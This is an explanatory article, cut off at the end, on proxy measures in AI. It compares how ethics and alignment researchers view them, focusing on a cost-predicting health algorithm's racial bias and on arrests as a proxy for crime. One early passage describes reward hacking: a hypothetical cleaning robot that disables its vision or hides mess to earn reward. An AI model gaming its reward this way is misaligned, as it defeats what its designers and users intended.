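# AI ethics researchers on proxy harm and existential risk

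## Proxies, and the two research communities that study them

A proxy is a measurable quantity that people use in place of the thing they care about. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) rely on proxies constantly, because a learning system must be trained towards a numerical target and most of what people want from it does not come as a number. For example, companies have no record of how good their employees are at their jobs, but they do have managers' ratings, so a developer may build a hiring system that predicts ratings and hope that they reflect job performance. Where they do not, the system will favour the sort of person managers rate highly, whatever the managers' reasons.

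Two groups of researchers focus on this gap. AI ethics researchers, who study fairness, accountability and transparency, have documented it in systems already in use, including an American health-care algorithm that predicted patients' costs instead of their medical need. Alignment researchers, who study how to make capable AI systems pursue what people intend, argue that the same gap could lead to catastrophe. Some of them think it poses an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. Many AI ethics researchers reject that conclusion, and some think the conclusion itself does harm.

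### The vocabulary

The *target* is the thing one cares about. A school grade is a proxy, and its target is what the pupil has learned. People often use a proxy because they cannot measure the target directly. A bad proxy can therefore go unnoticed for years, since they have nothing to check it against.

A proxy can enter an AI system as a *label*, the recorded outcome that developers train a model to predict. In a spam filter, the label might be whether earlier users pressed the "report spam" button. Some users will have pressed it on newsletters they had forgotten signing up for.

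A proxy can also enter as a *reward*, the score that a system learns to increase by trial and error. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes an imaginary office-cleaning robot that earns reward when it finds no mess. The robot could earn this reward by cleaning the office, but also by disabling its own vision, covering the mess with something it cannot see through, or hiding from people who might point out a new spill. Researchers use the term *reward hacking* for raising the reward in ways that fail to serve, or damage, what the designer wanted.

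*Optimisation pressure* is how hard a system searches for options that score well on the proxy. Someone who picks the best-rated of five nearby restaurants will probably eat well, but if they pick from fifty thousand using the same rating system, they are much more likely to land on one that bought its reviews.

*Goodhart's law* is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking its target once people pursue the measure itself. For example, a teacher can use a test to find out what a class knows, but the scores become a less reliable guide once the teacher starts drilling the class on that test.

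### Bankers, burglars and insurance clerks

Economists and social scientists worked out much of this in the 1970s, about people rather than machines. Goodhart's law is named after Charles Goodhart, a British economist who advised the Bank of England. Around 1970 he helped estimate how much money people and firms in Britain would hold at given levels of income and interest rates. The relationship looked stable, and the Bank used it as one argument for dropping direct limits on lending and relying on interest rates instead.

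Within a couple of years the relationship had broken down for broad money, the Bank's preferred measure, but held for a narrower one. Goodhart largely blamed the change of policy, which had led banks to compete by offering better rates on deposits. He also noticed that similar relationships were failing in most developed countries, and that they nearly always failed worst for the measure the central bank had chosen as its main indicator. In 1975, for a Reserve Bank of Australia conference on monetary economics in Sydney, he joked in a footnote that a statistical regularity will collapse once a government relies on it for control. The popular version, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", came later and uses "target" in the everyday sense of something people aim at.

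The American psychologist Donald Campbell came to a similar view from the evaluation of social programmes. In an essay from 1976, Campbell (2011) argued that the more officials use a number to make decisions, the more people will corrupt the number, and the more it will distort the work it was meant to monitor. Where superiors judged a police force by the share of crimes it solved, officers could corrupt the figure by not recording complaints until they had solved them. The measure also distorted justice, because a burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to unsolved burglaries, many of which somebody else had probably committed. Campbell also noted that people in Chicago trusted the barely guarded census figures more than the heavily guarded voting figures, and rightly, because jobs and money depended on the votes. He conceded that the evidence was mostly anecdotal.

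A proxy can fail even when nobody cheats. In *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B*, updated from a 1975 article, Kerr (1995) describes an insurance company that gave outstanding employees a raise only one percentage point higher than above-average ones. Employees lost the whole raise if they were absent or late three times in six months, so the company got attendance when it had hoped for performance. It also judged the accuracy of its claims payments by counting complaints and returned cheques. Customers complain about underpayment but tend to keep quiet about overpayment, so new clerks soon learned to pay when in doubt. Kerr lists as one cause managers' fascination with "objective" criteria, the simple, countable standards that work well only where the job is highly predictable.

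In all these stories, someone has a reason to change the number. In the cases that concern alignment researchers, the AI system has that reason. In many of the cases that AI ethics researchers document, no person or system does. A developer chose a poor measure at the start, and the system reproduced it accurately.

### Where the researchers work, and on what

AI ethics researchers have two main conferences, the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT) and the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES), both dating from 2018. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, used the proceedings of both to map the field. They found no peer-reviewed conference dedicated to AI safety, the broader field to which alignment belongs. Much safety research appears as preprints and blog posts, so they had to fill out their collection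 from the websites of 35 laboratories and individual researchers. Peer-reviewed safety papers appear almost entirely at the big machine-learning and language-processing conferences, according to Silva and Oduro (2026) in *Whose Safety?*.

The disciplines differ as well. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace AI ethics to critical theory, applied ethics, and science and technology studies, the social study of how scientific and technical work is done. AI ethics researchers typically study systems used inside institutions. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh list facial recognition, software that manages workers, and automated decisions that people cannot contest. Studying these requires finding out what happened to the people affected. Silva and Oduro, who write as critics of the safety field, found that ethics papers draw on participants,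 deployed systems and audits at least six times as often as safety papers do, though about two-thirds of ethics papers also use automated metrics.

Roytburg and Miller trace safety research to the writings of Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky about machines far more intelligent than people. Effective altruism, a movement devoted to doing the most good with the means available, has strongly influenced its priorities. *Concrete Problems*, written by researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, turned these worries into an engineering agenda. It set out five problems that researchers could start experimenting on at once. One was reward hacking. Another was side effects, as when a robot rewarded only for moving a box knocks over a vase in its path. Both come from writing down the wrong objective, which leads to harm "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data".

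Researchers in this community typically study agents, which are systems that act on their surroundings and learn from the results. More recently they have also studied large language models. Amodei and colleagues expected the danger to grow as systems became more autonomous, and thought that systems that only give recommendations to human users typically have "relatively limited potential to cause harm". An AI ethics researcher would dispute that with good reason, because the health-care algorithm did little more than produce a score for people to act on.

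Each community's diagnosis fits the systems it studies. Roytburg and Miller observe that when a system fails, safety researchers tend to attribute the failure to a badly specified objective, while ethics researchers attribute it to an institution that has built old inequities into software and spread them. Safety researchers ask how to get the system to follow the objective its designers meant, and ethics researchers ask whose interests that objective represented.

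### What divides them, and what the labels hide

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful AI systems. More than 30,000 people signed it. Some of the sharpest criticism came from other researchers working to reduce the harms of AI. They said the letter focused on speculative risks and overlooked the damage that AI companies were already doing.

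In *Views on AI aren't binary*, first posted in 2023, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) trace that quarrel to a difference in credence, the probability that each side gives to AI escaping human control. Alignment researchers generally think that if the technology keeps developing, someone will eventually be able to build autonomous agents that nobody can control. AI ethics researchers generally consider this impossible, or too unlikely to matter for the foreseeable future. A pause therefore looks like a modest precaution to someone who expects uncontrollable agents. Someone who doesn't expect them may see money and attention going to a fantasy, and may start to question the motives of the people promoting it.

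Bristow and colleagues say only that this is "arguably" one of the root differences, and they survey neither group. The claim is still plausible, but it leaves a more specific question open, which is why two groups that have both watched systems pursue the wrong quantity have such different estimates of where that leads.

The two communities also differ in their values, regardless of the probabilities they assign to the risks. According to the same account, alignment researchers lean utilitarian and seek to protect the greatest number of people, including future generations, while AI ethics researchers prioritize those who already carry the heaviest burdens.

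These are tendencies, and Bristow and colleagues stress that the two camps are stereotypes. They advise readers who are short of time to skip the description of the camps and go straight to the part that argues against it. The camps' names are also misleading, because concern for people in the distant future is an ethical position, so "ethics" cannot belong to one side. Nor can "safety", since biased police software is a safety matter for the people it is used against. Researchers are usually sorted by whether they worry about harm that is already happening or about human extinction, but many people worry about both.

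*Concrete Problems* fits the stereotype poorly. It declares strong support for work on fairness and privacy. It also sets aside superintelligence scenarios, arguing that one can discuss accidents productively without them and that talk of them can become needlessly speculative.

In AI ethics, documenting a proxy harm is separate from rejecting existential risk, and different people often do each. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh classified papers from FAccT and AIES with the help of a language model. About 1.5% of the papers rejected the safety field's framing outright, and three-quarters never mentioned the field. Researchers who don't mention the field may still disagree with it, and critics of existential risk have often argued in open letters and on social media, which a count of conference papers misses. Some researchers have done both kinds of work. Timnit Gebru helped to document unequal error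 rates in face analysis in 2018, and in 2024 she and Émile Torres argued that the AI safety movement has intellectual roots in eugenics.

A researcher can document harm from proxies without taking a position on extinction. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues, who exposed the health-care algorithm, made a claim about a product in use, and that claim holds whatever one believes about extinction. A researcher who dismisses the risk of extinction, or who predicts extinction, needs a further claim about what future systems will be able to do and whether people will be able to correct them.

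## The health-risk algorithm that predicted cost instead of need

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied a commercial algorithm that American hospitals and insurers used to choose patients for extra care. Their paper, *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (*Science*, October 2019), found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. The algorithm predicted how much each patient would cost, and the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients.

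Companies usually keep such products secret, so researchers have to probe them from outside and guess the cause of any disparity they find. This team could trace the bias to its source because they had the algorithm's inputs and scores, knew which label the developer had trained it to predict, and had records of what happened to the patients afterwards.

### What the score was for

"High-risk care management" programmes give people with complex health needs a team of dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. Places are expensive and limited, so health systems want to give them to the patients who will benefit most. Identifying those patients is hard because it requires estimating how each would fare with and without the programme. Health systems instead assume that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most.

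Developers then made a second substitution by predicting cost instead of need, which was normal in the industry. When the Society of Actuaries evaluated the ten most widely used algorithms of this kind, it judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year.

At the hospital in the study, the algorithm scored each patient once a year. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their primary care doctors, who reviewed information from the patients' records and considered whether to enrol them.

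### How the researchers measured illness

Obermeyer and colleagues studied primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The main sample contained 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White, observed over about 100,000 patient-years. All had insurance, about 71% through commercial plans and the rest through Medicare, the public programme that mainly covers older people.

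The algorithm used insurance claims from one year to predict total medical spending in the next. The claims data included age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medications and detailed costs, but the developer had left out race.

The researchers used the hospital's electronic health records to measure how ill patients were. They counted each patient's active chronic conditions in the year the score was meant to predict, and looked at blood pressure, cholesterol, and tests for diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia. A blood test result does not depend on how much was spent on the patient that year, although it exists only if someone ordered the test.

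They then asked whether patients with the same score had the same outcome on average, whatever their race. Statisticians call this property calibration. If *R* is the risk score and *Y* the outcome, it requires that

E[*Y* | *R*, White] = E[*Y* | *R*, Black],

where E stands for the average one would expect. The researchers ran this test with illness as the outcome and again with cost.

### Equal scores, unequal illness

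The algorithm failed as a predictor of illness. At the 97th percentile, where enrolment became automatic, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8, a difference of 26.3%. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same scores. The researchers calculated from earlier medical studies that the gap in blood pressure implied a 7.6% difference in death rates and the gap in blood sugar implied a 30% difference.

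To measure the disparity's effect on enrolment, the researchers simulated a programme without it. They compared White patients just above a risk-score cut-off with Black patients just below it, and swapped them whenever the Black patient was sicker, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. With the cut-off at the 97th percentile, the swaps raised the Black share of patients identified for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

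The 46.5% is best read as a measure of the disparity's size. The swaps relied on illnesses that patients turned out to have, which no algorithm could know in advance, and each one replaced a White patient with a Black patient. A retrained algorithm would produce a smaller change, as the ones the researchers built did.

The starting figure of 17.7% doesn't account for Black patients being much sicker, with an average of 1.9 active chronic conditions against 1.2 for White patients. The figure could easily have reassured someone, because Black patients made up 11.9% of the sample and so were already over-represented among those identified for the programme.

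The algorithm predicted cost well for both Black and White patients, as its developer had intended. At the median score, Black patients later had costs of $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059.

The two results are consistent because Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. When the researchers compared patients with the same specific illnesses, the gap was still $1,144. The raw averages don't show this gap because Black patients were so much sicker that they cost more overall, $8,442 a year against $7,540.

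Black patients had lower costs for inpatient surgery and outpatient specialists, but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons why the health system spent less on them overall. Poorer patients can struggle to get to a clinic or take time off work even when they have insurance. Doctors may treat Black patients differently, and Black patients may have less trust in doctors. In one randomised trial, Black patients took up more of the recommended preventive care when the doctor was also Black.

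The paper draws the conclusion bluntly: "accurate prediction of costs necessarily means being racially biased on health".

### A worked example

Suppose two groups of patients are equally ill. Each chronic condition leads to $1,000 of spending a year in group A, but only $700 in group B, whose members live further from a clinic. A hospital enrols anyone with a predicted cost of at least $5,000.

A patient in group A with five conditions qualifies for a nurse. A patient in group B needs eight conditions to qualify, because $5,000 ÷ $700 is about 7.1. A group B patient with seven conditions will cost $4,900 and miss out.

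Even if the developer improved the model until it predicted everyone's spending to the dollar, the patient with seven conditions would still miss out, because $4,900 was the correct prediction of that patient's spending.

If a group spends *s* dollars per condition, patients in that group with a predicted cost of *c* have *c* ÷ *s* conditions on average. Patients with the same predicted cost therefore differ in expected need whenever their groups differ in *s*. Moving the cut-off does not remove this difference, because patients in group B must be about 43% sicker than patients in group A to reach any cut-off.

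This is *label-choice bias*, unequal treatment caused by a label that tracks the target differently for different groups. A label can be very inaccurate without causing this bias. For example, if both groups spent $700 per condition, the hospital could lower its cut-off to $3,500 and enrol everyone with five conditions.

A model that predicts cost less accurately can be fairer. Suppose the two groups are the same size, and the model uses only each patient's number of conditions. It will predict $850 per condition, the average spending, for everyone. Its cost predictions will be too low for group A and too high for group B, but patients in both groups will qualify with six conditions. If the developer adds information that reveals each patient's group, the cost predictions will improve and the unfairness will return.

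The hospital could not release its patients' records, so Obermeyer's team published a synthetic dataset with the same statistical patterns. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, used it to train two models to predict future cost. One used all the available data, including demographics and past spending, while the other used only measures of current health. At every programme size, the model with less information identified more of the patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the following year. It also selected more Black patients for the programme.

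They proved a general result about when to leave an input out. Take people who are alike in every other input. If those with more of the extra input tend to score higher on the label but lower on the target, or the reverse, then leaving it out will generally give better predictions of the target. (The simple version of the proof assumes that the prediction changes in a straight line with the extra input.)

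Their main illustration comes from criminal justice, where courts want to predict crime but have records only of arrests. If two people have the same arrest record and one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood, that person probably committed fewer offences, because the police there catch more of them. That person is also more likely to be arrested again. A model trained on arrests will therefore use the neighbourhood to raise the score of the person who is less likely to offend. If labels differ from the target only by random error, more information helps as usual.

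Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl (2024), in *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias*, used the same synthetic data to test the effect of adding race to a model that predicted cost. Without race, among patients with the same score, White patients cost more and Black patients had more chronic conditions. Adding race roughly eliminated the difference in cost at the 55th percentile, the cut-off for referral to a doctor, but increased the difference in illness. A developer who checked the second model only against cost would have thought that adding race had solved the problem.

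### Changing the label

The programmes exist in part to save money, so a vendor could argue that cost was what its customers cared about, and Obermeyer and colleagues call the choice of cost reasonable. But they point out that the programmes mainly prevent the crises that put people in hospital, and increase spending on primary care and help at home. Even a hospital that wanted only to save money would therefore have reason to look for patients with avoidable costs, meaning those from emergency visits and hospital stays.

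The researchers therefore trained three models of their own in the same way, each with a different label. They used two-thirds of the data for training and tested the models on the rest. For the top 3% of patients under each model, the table shows their share of each outcome and how many of them were Black.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3% |
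|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The 14.1% is lower than the 17.7% in the simulation because it comes from a new cost model that the researchers trained on the hospital's own patients, while the developer had trained the original on national data.

Each model did best on its own label, but none did badly on the others. The choice of label had a much larger effect on which patients were selected. Switching from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the Black share of the top group. It also made the model noticeably worse at finding the most expensive patients, since the top group then accounted for 12.1% of all costs instead of 16.5%.

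Doctors made the final enrollment decision for most patients, but they did little to correct the scores. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. If the hospital had chosen patients at random within each score band, keeping its actual enrollment rates, the figure would have been 18.3%. The researchers credit doctors with undoing a small part of the bias, but by their own statistical test this difference could easily be due to chance. If the hospital had picked the patients with the worst predicted health within each band, 26.9% would have been Black.

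After finishing the analysis, the researchers contacted the algorithm's developer, whom they did not name. The developer repeated the analysis on its own national dataset of 3,695,943 commercially insured patients and got the same result. Black patients in that dataset had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same risk scores.

The researchers and the developer then tried a fix together. They kept the developer's sample, inputs and training process, but replaced future cost with an index that combined predictions of health and cost. The excess fell by 84%, from 48,772 conditions to 7,758. This did not require adding race to the model or adjusting its scores afterwards. The index still included cost, which may account for some of the remaining bias.

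### How well the finding has held up

The main analysis covered one hospital, so its findings might not apply elsewhere. The developer's replication addresses much of that concern, as does a check on national survey data from the same year. *Understanding racial bias in health using the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey data* (2019) compared Black and White people in the group with the highest medical spending. The Black people in that group had slightly higher costs but were considerably sicker, with more emergency visits and nights in hospital.

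A count of chronic conditions is itself a proxy, because patients have to see a doctor before anyone can diagnose them, and the same barriers that reduce spending on Black patients can hide their illnesses. *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues, 2021), a guide for organisations that use such algorithms, acknowledges this and recommends checking several measures of health against one another. If Black patients go undiagnosed more often, the true gap in illness is larger than the study found.

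The sickest patients may not be the right ones to enrol, because some may be too ill for extra appointments to make much difference. The study adopted the health systems' assumption that patients with the greatest need would benefit most. It showed that the algorithm predicted need poorly, but it did not test who gained most from the programme.

The programme can also distort the label. Guerdan and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error*, reanalysed the released data and found that cost misrepresented illness to a different degree among enrolled patients than among others. This is probably because nurses who watch patients closely send them for more care, so enrolled patients cost more than others with the same number of conditions. If a hospital retrained a cost model on its own records, the model would learn partly from the hospital's past enrolment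 decisions. Guerdan and colleagues think the main result probably still holds, because the original team had checked whether the programme affected Black and White patients differently.

*Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that a conventional test of construct validity, which checks whether a measure captures the intended concept, would have shown cost to be a sound measure of how much care people use. Cost is a good measure of care received, but anyone who had tested it against illness, as Obermeyer's team did, would have seen it fail.

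*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) offers a more automated check, a statistic that compares how readily a model can learn from different groups' data. Among patients at high predicted risk, the statistic differed sharply between Black and White patients when the label was total cost, but did not differ significantly when the label was chronic conditions. A hospital could use such a check to choose between labels before building a model, but someone still has to think of the better label and have the data for it.

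### "Valued less"

In *Assessing risk, automating racism*, a commentary in the same issue of *Science*, Ruha Benjamin (2019) praised the researchers for finding the exact mechanism and for measuring illness more carefully than the developer had. But Benjamin, who works in African American studies at Princeton, thought their language hid the people responsible. They had written that "something about the interactions" between Black patients and the health care system reduces the care those patients use, and Benjamin called the cause institutional and individual racism. She wrote that Black patients do not cost less so much as they are "valued less". She also wrote that the medical industry has not earned Black patients' trust, where others describe the problem as those patients' lack of trust.

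Benjamin illustrated the point with Henrietta Lacks, a Black mother of five who went to Johns Hopkins Hospital in 1951 with what proved to be cancer. The hospital admitted her to a segregated ward, and she died. Benjamin imagined the same hospital with a modern risk tool that predicts cost. The tool gives Lacks a low score because hospitals have spent little on patients like her. The staff send her home because of the score, without needing to intend any harm. By the time she returns, the cancer has advanced, and she dies.

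The criticism affects what counts as a repair. In the worked example, the hospital could predict the number of conditions instead, or someone could make sure that group B gets $1,000 of care per condition. Either would make enrolment fair, but only the second helps the patients in group B who are not ill enough for the programme. Benjamin makes the same argument about the real algorithm, saying that if institutions valued Black people more, care for Black patients would not cost less, and even a cost predictor might work similarly for everyone. She also wants tools that assess how institutions produce risk, not only which individuals are at risk.

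Changing the label is still worth doing, because a developer can retrain a model far sooner than a country can equalise its medical care. But the 84% is a reduction in the scores' bias, and the spending gap of $1,801 per patient would remain.

### From one algorithm to a general warning

Sendhil Mullainathan and Ziad Obermeyer, who helped write the *Science* paper, had already written in 2017 about errors in the labels that medical algorithms learn from. They returned to the subject in *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B* (2021), whose title adapts Kerr's about rewarding A while hoping for B. They argue that models trained on mismeasured proxies can reproduce racial bias and spread it more widely, and they consider this bias distinct from other kinds and harder to detect.

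The *Playbook*, which both men helped to write, explains the difference with pulse oximeters, the devices that estimate blood oxygen by shining light through the skin. They measure the right quantity but perform worse on Black patients, probably because their makers tested them mainly on White ones. Comparing their readings with true oxygen levels in each group would reveal the fault. Comparing the health-risk algorithm's predictions with actual costs would not have revealed its fault, because the predictions were accurate for both groups. The *Playbook* compares algorithms to the genie in a joke who grants the wish "I want to be rich!" by naming the speaker Rich.

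They recommend that an organisation write down what it wants each algorithm to predict, then find out what the algorithm actually predicts. The second step can take persistence. In their example, a team leader describes a product as a "risk engine" that finds patients who need attention, and only the developer's promotional material shows that it predicts cost.

By then the authors had worked with dozens of organisations and found that mismatched labels were the most common source of bias. Emergency departments across the United States decide who to see first partly by how many resources a nurse expects each patient to use, and that estimate varies with race and insurance. Clinics use past missed appointments to predict future ones, without separating people who chose not to come from people who had no way of getting there. Algorithms that grade arthritis from knee X-rays learn from radiologists,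 who overlook some causes of pain in underserved groups.

Sometimes the data for a better label do not exist, and an organisation has to collect them. One organisation working with the researchers wanted to find people with poorly controlled diabetes. A model trained on all its patients would have treated anyone without a blood sugar test as healthy, including people who could not get to a doctor. The organisation instead trained the model only on patients who had taken the test, used it to predict who else was likely to have high blood sugar, and planned to send those people home testing kits. In early results, the model disproportionately flagged patients of colour and people in poorer neighbourhoods.

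### What developers and regulators did

In 2019, eight of the largest American health insurers, two major hospitals and the Society of Actuaries all declined to comment for Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*. The algorithm's developer, however, began working with the researchers, who were unpaid and hoped to bring better labels into a future version of the product. The researchers also offered free help to other organisations, according to NIHCM's *Research Insights*, a summary by the foundation that funded the study.

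Obermeyer told Scientific American that medicine needs AI because people cannot manage millions of health care variables alone, and added that "humans are biased, too". He wanted developers to audit their products before using them on patients.

Voluntary repair had limits. In June 2021, nearly two years after the study, the *Playbook* still described biased algorithms as "deployed throughout the healthcare system". It urged accreditors to certify organisations that had listed their algorithms and checked them for bias, and suggested that regulators use the same lists to decide what to investigate. In *Holding algorithmic bias at bay*, from the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business, Emily Joy Bembeneck, who co-wrote the *Playbook*, said better regulation was among the best ways to deal with the problem. *Guiding principles to address the impact of algorithm bias* later called for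 developers and health systems to explain their algorithms, involve patients throughout, and accept accountability for fair outcomes.

In 2024 the US Department of Health and Human Services issued a rule that barred hospitals and insurers receiving federal money from discriminating through tools that support decisions about patient care. The rule also required them to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use traits such as race, sex or age as inputs. That requirement would help them find an algorithm that adjusts its scores by race, but a hospital could have checked every input to the algorithm in the *Science* study and still missed the fault in its label.

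## How AI ethics researchers explain proxy harm

The researchers who exposed the flaw in the health-risk algorithm could check its scores against blood tests. Most institutions that score people have no comparable check. A school district cannot look up how good a teacher is, and a court cannot look up whether a defendant will commit another crime. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2021) used ideas from the social sciences to explain what goes wrong when institutions score people on things they cannot measure directly.

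### From a concept to a number

Jacobs and Wallach call a target of this kind an *unobservable theoretical construct*. A *measurement model* describes the assumed link between the construct and something people can observe. The simplest model of socioeconomic status equates it with income, which places an artist with a large fortune and a small income near the bottom.

Recording the observable thing also introduces errors. If *h* is a person's height and ε is the error, a measurement gives *h* + ε. With a good ruler, the errors are random and centred on zero, so the average of many measurements approaches the true height. On dating websites, both men and women exaggerate their height, and men exaggerate more, so the average of thousands of profiles would still be too high.

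Some claimants in Britain lost money because the Universal Credit benefits system counted all the wages they received in a one-month window, which began when they applied, as one month's earnings. Human Rights Watch found that someone paid £1,000 on 30 March and again on 29 April could appear to have earned £2,000 in a month, and so lose benefit. The developers could have caught the mistake by checking whether a claimant's recorded income changed when the window started on a different day.

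A measure is *reliable* if it gives similar results when the thing it measures has not changed. Tim Clifford, a New York City teacher with more than 26 years' experience, scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next on a model that rated teachers by changes in their pupils' test scores. His teaching is very unlikely to have changed that much, which suggests the scores were unreliable.

A reliable measure can still be wrong, like bathroom scales that always read five kilograms too heavy. Reliability is therefore separate from construct validity, the degree to which a measure captures the intended concept. Jacobs and Wallach divide construct validity into seven kinds. Their examples include the teacher scores and COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending.

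| Kind of validity | What to check | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Whether the results look plausible | Income passes as a measure of status, since it ranks a chief executive above a barista |
| Content | Whether the measure covers the whole concept and nothing else | COMPAS relies on arrests, which leave out undetected crimes and include false arrests |
| Convergent | Whether it agrees with trusted measures of the same concept | Sarah Wysocki, a fifth-grade teacher, got a low score despite excellent reviews from the principal, colleagues and parents |
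| Discriminant | Whether it tracks some other concept by mistake | A measure of status that matched gender perfectly would be suspect |
| Predictive | Whether it predicts related facts that nobody used to build it | Black and White patients with the same predicted cost were not equally ill |
| Hypothesis | Whether it supports what researchers believe about the concept | People of low status tend to have worse health, but wealthy students with low incomes are often healthy |
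| Consequential | What happens when people use it | Schools manipulated teacher scores, and teachers taught to the test |

Jacobs and Wallach argue that many of the harms fairness researchers study result directly from a mismatch between a construct and its measure. They support this with cases but don't count how many harms fit. Their definition also makes the claim easier to defend, because if harmful consequences count as a failure of validity, some harms are mismatches by definition. But the benefit payments, the teacher scores and the health-risk algorithm were also inaccurate, so the claim does not depend on the definition.

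An experiment in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) gives it some independent support. Using seven datasets, the researchers removed some or all of the disadvantaged group from the training data. They also switched some of that group's labels from favourable to unfavourable, then tested the resulting models on uncorrupted data. False labels could do far more damage than missing people, especially when other inputs revealed who belonged to the group. Missing people did less damage than implied by the common explanation that AI is unfair because its training data contain too few people from disadvantaged groups. The researchers chose how much of each fault to inject, so the experiment doesn't show how common each is in practice.

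### Arrest as a stand-in for crime

Northpointe, the developer of COMPAS, defines reoffending as "a new misdemeanor or felony arrest within two years". In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that the tool wrongly scored Black defendants as high risk more often than white defendants. Northpointe replied that a high score meant the same probability of reoffending for both groups. Researchers then proved that a tool like COMPAS cannot meet both standards when the groups reoffend at different rates.

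Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, point out that much of this debate took arrests as the truth. A tool could meet either standard on arrests and fail it on actual offending. For someone who commits at most one offence,

P(arrest) = P(offence) × P(arrest | offence),

leaving wrongful arrests aside. If the last term is the same for everyone, ranking people by their risk of arrest also ranks them by their risk of offending. If it varies, the two rankings can differ.

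Defenders of these tools often argue that arrests for violent crime nearly meet this condition, because police have little discretion over whether to make them. Fogliato and colleagues checked this against about 3.5 million violent incidents with one victim and one offender, which police in 16 US states recorded between 2007 and 2016. The table gives the share that led to an arrest.

| Offence | White offenders | Black offenders |
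|---|---|---|
| Murder | 73% | 67% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |

Much of the lower arrest rate for Black offenders comes from where the crimes happened. Police made an arrest in 26% of simple assaults in Memphis and 54% in Nashville, and within each city they arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates. But Memphis accounted for 51% of Tennessee's simple assaults by Black offenders and only 5% of those by white offenders. The researchers suggest that police may put less effort into crimes against Black victims, or that residents who distrust the police may cooperate less, but they could not tell from their data which explanation was right.

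Suppose two people, one in Memphis and one in Nashville, each have a 40% chance of committing one simple assault, which someone reports to the police. At those arrest rates, the person in Memphis has about a 10% chance of arrest and the person in Nashville about 22%. A tool trained on arrests across Tennessee would therefore tend to underestimate the risk from people in places like Memphis. It would also tend to underestimate the risk from sex offenders, because so few rapes lead to an arrest.

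These figures cover only crimes that police knew about, and victims reported only about two in five violent crimes in 2019. Some police agencies may also leave out incidents that did not lead to an arrest, which would exaggerate the differences between places.

For drug crime, the error is in the opposite direction. Kristian Lum and William Isaac fed drug-crime records from Oakland, California, into the algorithm of PredPol, a company whose software forecast where crimes would happen (The Markup, 2021). Surveys suggest that people of all races use drugs at similar rates. But police who followed the forecasts would have targeted Black people at about twice the rate of white people, according to Science News' *Data-driven crime prediction fails to erase human bias*.

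The simulation also produced a feedback loop. Officers find more crime where they patrol more, and their reports then lead the software to send them back. In the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* (2016), Lum argued that this would happen even if the initial records were representative.

Critics objected that PredPol did not forecast drug crime and worked from crime reports instead of arrests. Lum replied that drug crime, unlike other crimes, can be checked independently against health surveys, and that crime reports also depend on where police look and who calls them. PredPol's founders later found that in Los Angeles the arrest rate for people of colour was about the same whether software or human analysts chose the locations. This is evidence the software was no worse than the analysts, but both may have been sending officers to the wrong places.

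The errors can also build on each other. As *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) points out, a judge may be more likely to detain someone by mistake because another algorithm had already skewed the local arrest data. Two people with the same arrest record may also have committed very different amounts of crime. Yet developers often call a court tool objective because it gives the same score to people with the same age, gender and arrest record, according to *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026).

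Nobody can work out the size of this error from arrest data alone. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues studied whether a risk model should use the location of the arrest, using 25,918 felony arrest cases from a large American county. They had to simulate the defendants' true offending, since no record of it exists. The answer depended on how much they assumed neighbourhood affects crime.

### One goal out of several

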